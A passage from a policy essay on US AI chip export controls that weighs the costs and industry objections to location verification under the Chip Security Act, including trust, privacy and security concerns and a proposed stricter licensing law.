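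The case for spending public money on follow-up is stronger. By the estimates above, $10 million a year would pay for follow-up and random inspections for about 1.7 million chips, and both would reduce plain smuggling immediately. But this is a poor reason for a chipmaker to delay stronger keys, because its hardware engineers can't do BIS's investigations and it can pay for the keys out of its own revenue. BIS should change its priorities if it confirms even one copied key, because the next evader could probably copy another for much less.

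### Objections from industry

NVIDIA questions whether the problem is large enough to need these measures. According to Infobae, the company told MIT Technology Review in early October that the known diversion was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's median estimate that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power.

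Trade associations say that location technology must be "validated at a global deployment scale" before the Chip Security Act can take effect. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that companies are opposing deployment and then citing the lack of deployment as a reason to wait. The advocates have the better argument on timed check-ins. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported in September 2025 that developers had already demonstrated these check-ins on H100s, and NVIDIA has since built its own version. The Commerce Department could still start in one or two countries to see how many honest customers fail the check. Fingerprints, however, are not ready for a mandate.

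The direct costs of checking are small. Grunewald estimates that inspections would cost $2.50 a year per chip, or 0.005% of the purchase price. Industry executives are more worried about losing customers. They told reporters that mandatory tracking would discourage export deals, and trade groups say it would give Chinese competitors more of the market, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. The CAIS Action Fund argues that location checks would instead let the US approve more exports with less risk. Neither side can prove its prediction, but Huawei's supply problems mean that few buyers could switch to its Ascend chips in the next year or two.

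The trust objection is stronger. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include NVIDIA, makes it in a Dataquest column, *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. The column says that allies increasingly doubt the privacy and security of American technology, although it calls these doubts unfounded. It objects in particular to the bill's mention of "workload verification", which could mean reporting to the US government what customers run on their chips. Export enforcement can find missing chips without that information, so Congress could drop workload verification and lose little.

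Less intrusive designs may also help. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes machines that check only whether neighbouring machines are still present. A smuggler would have to move the whole group together to avoid triggering an alarm.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that location features would create new vulnerabilities in the systems that use the chips. China's cybersecurity regulator has also questioned NVIDIA about possible backdoors. NVIDIA denies its chips have any, and software experts say it could add location checks without making its products less secure, according to Republic World. Any new code carries some risk, but a program that can only read and report data gives an attacker much less to exploit than one that can stop a chip.

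The Chip Security Act would reveal where chips are without disabling them. But Infobae reports that the act's cosponsor Bill Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. This would make the security objection much more serious, because an attacker who took over the licensing system might be able to shut down data centres around the world. Like region locking, the law would also give buyers of smuggled chips a reason to pay for false identities.
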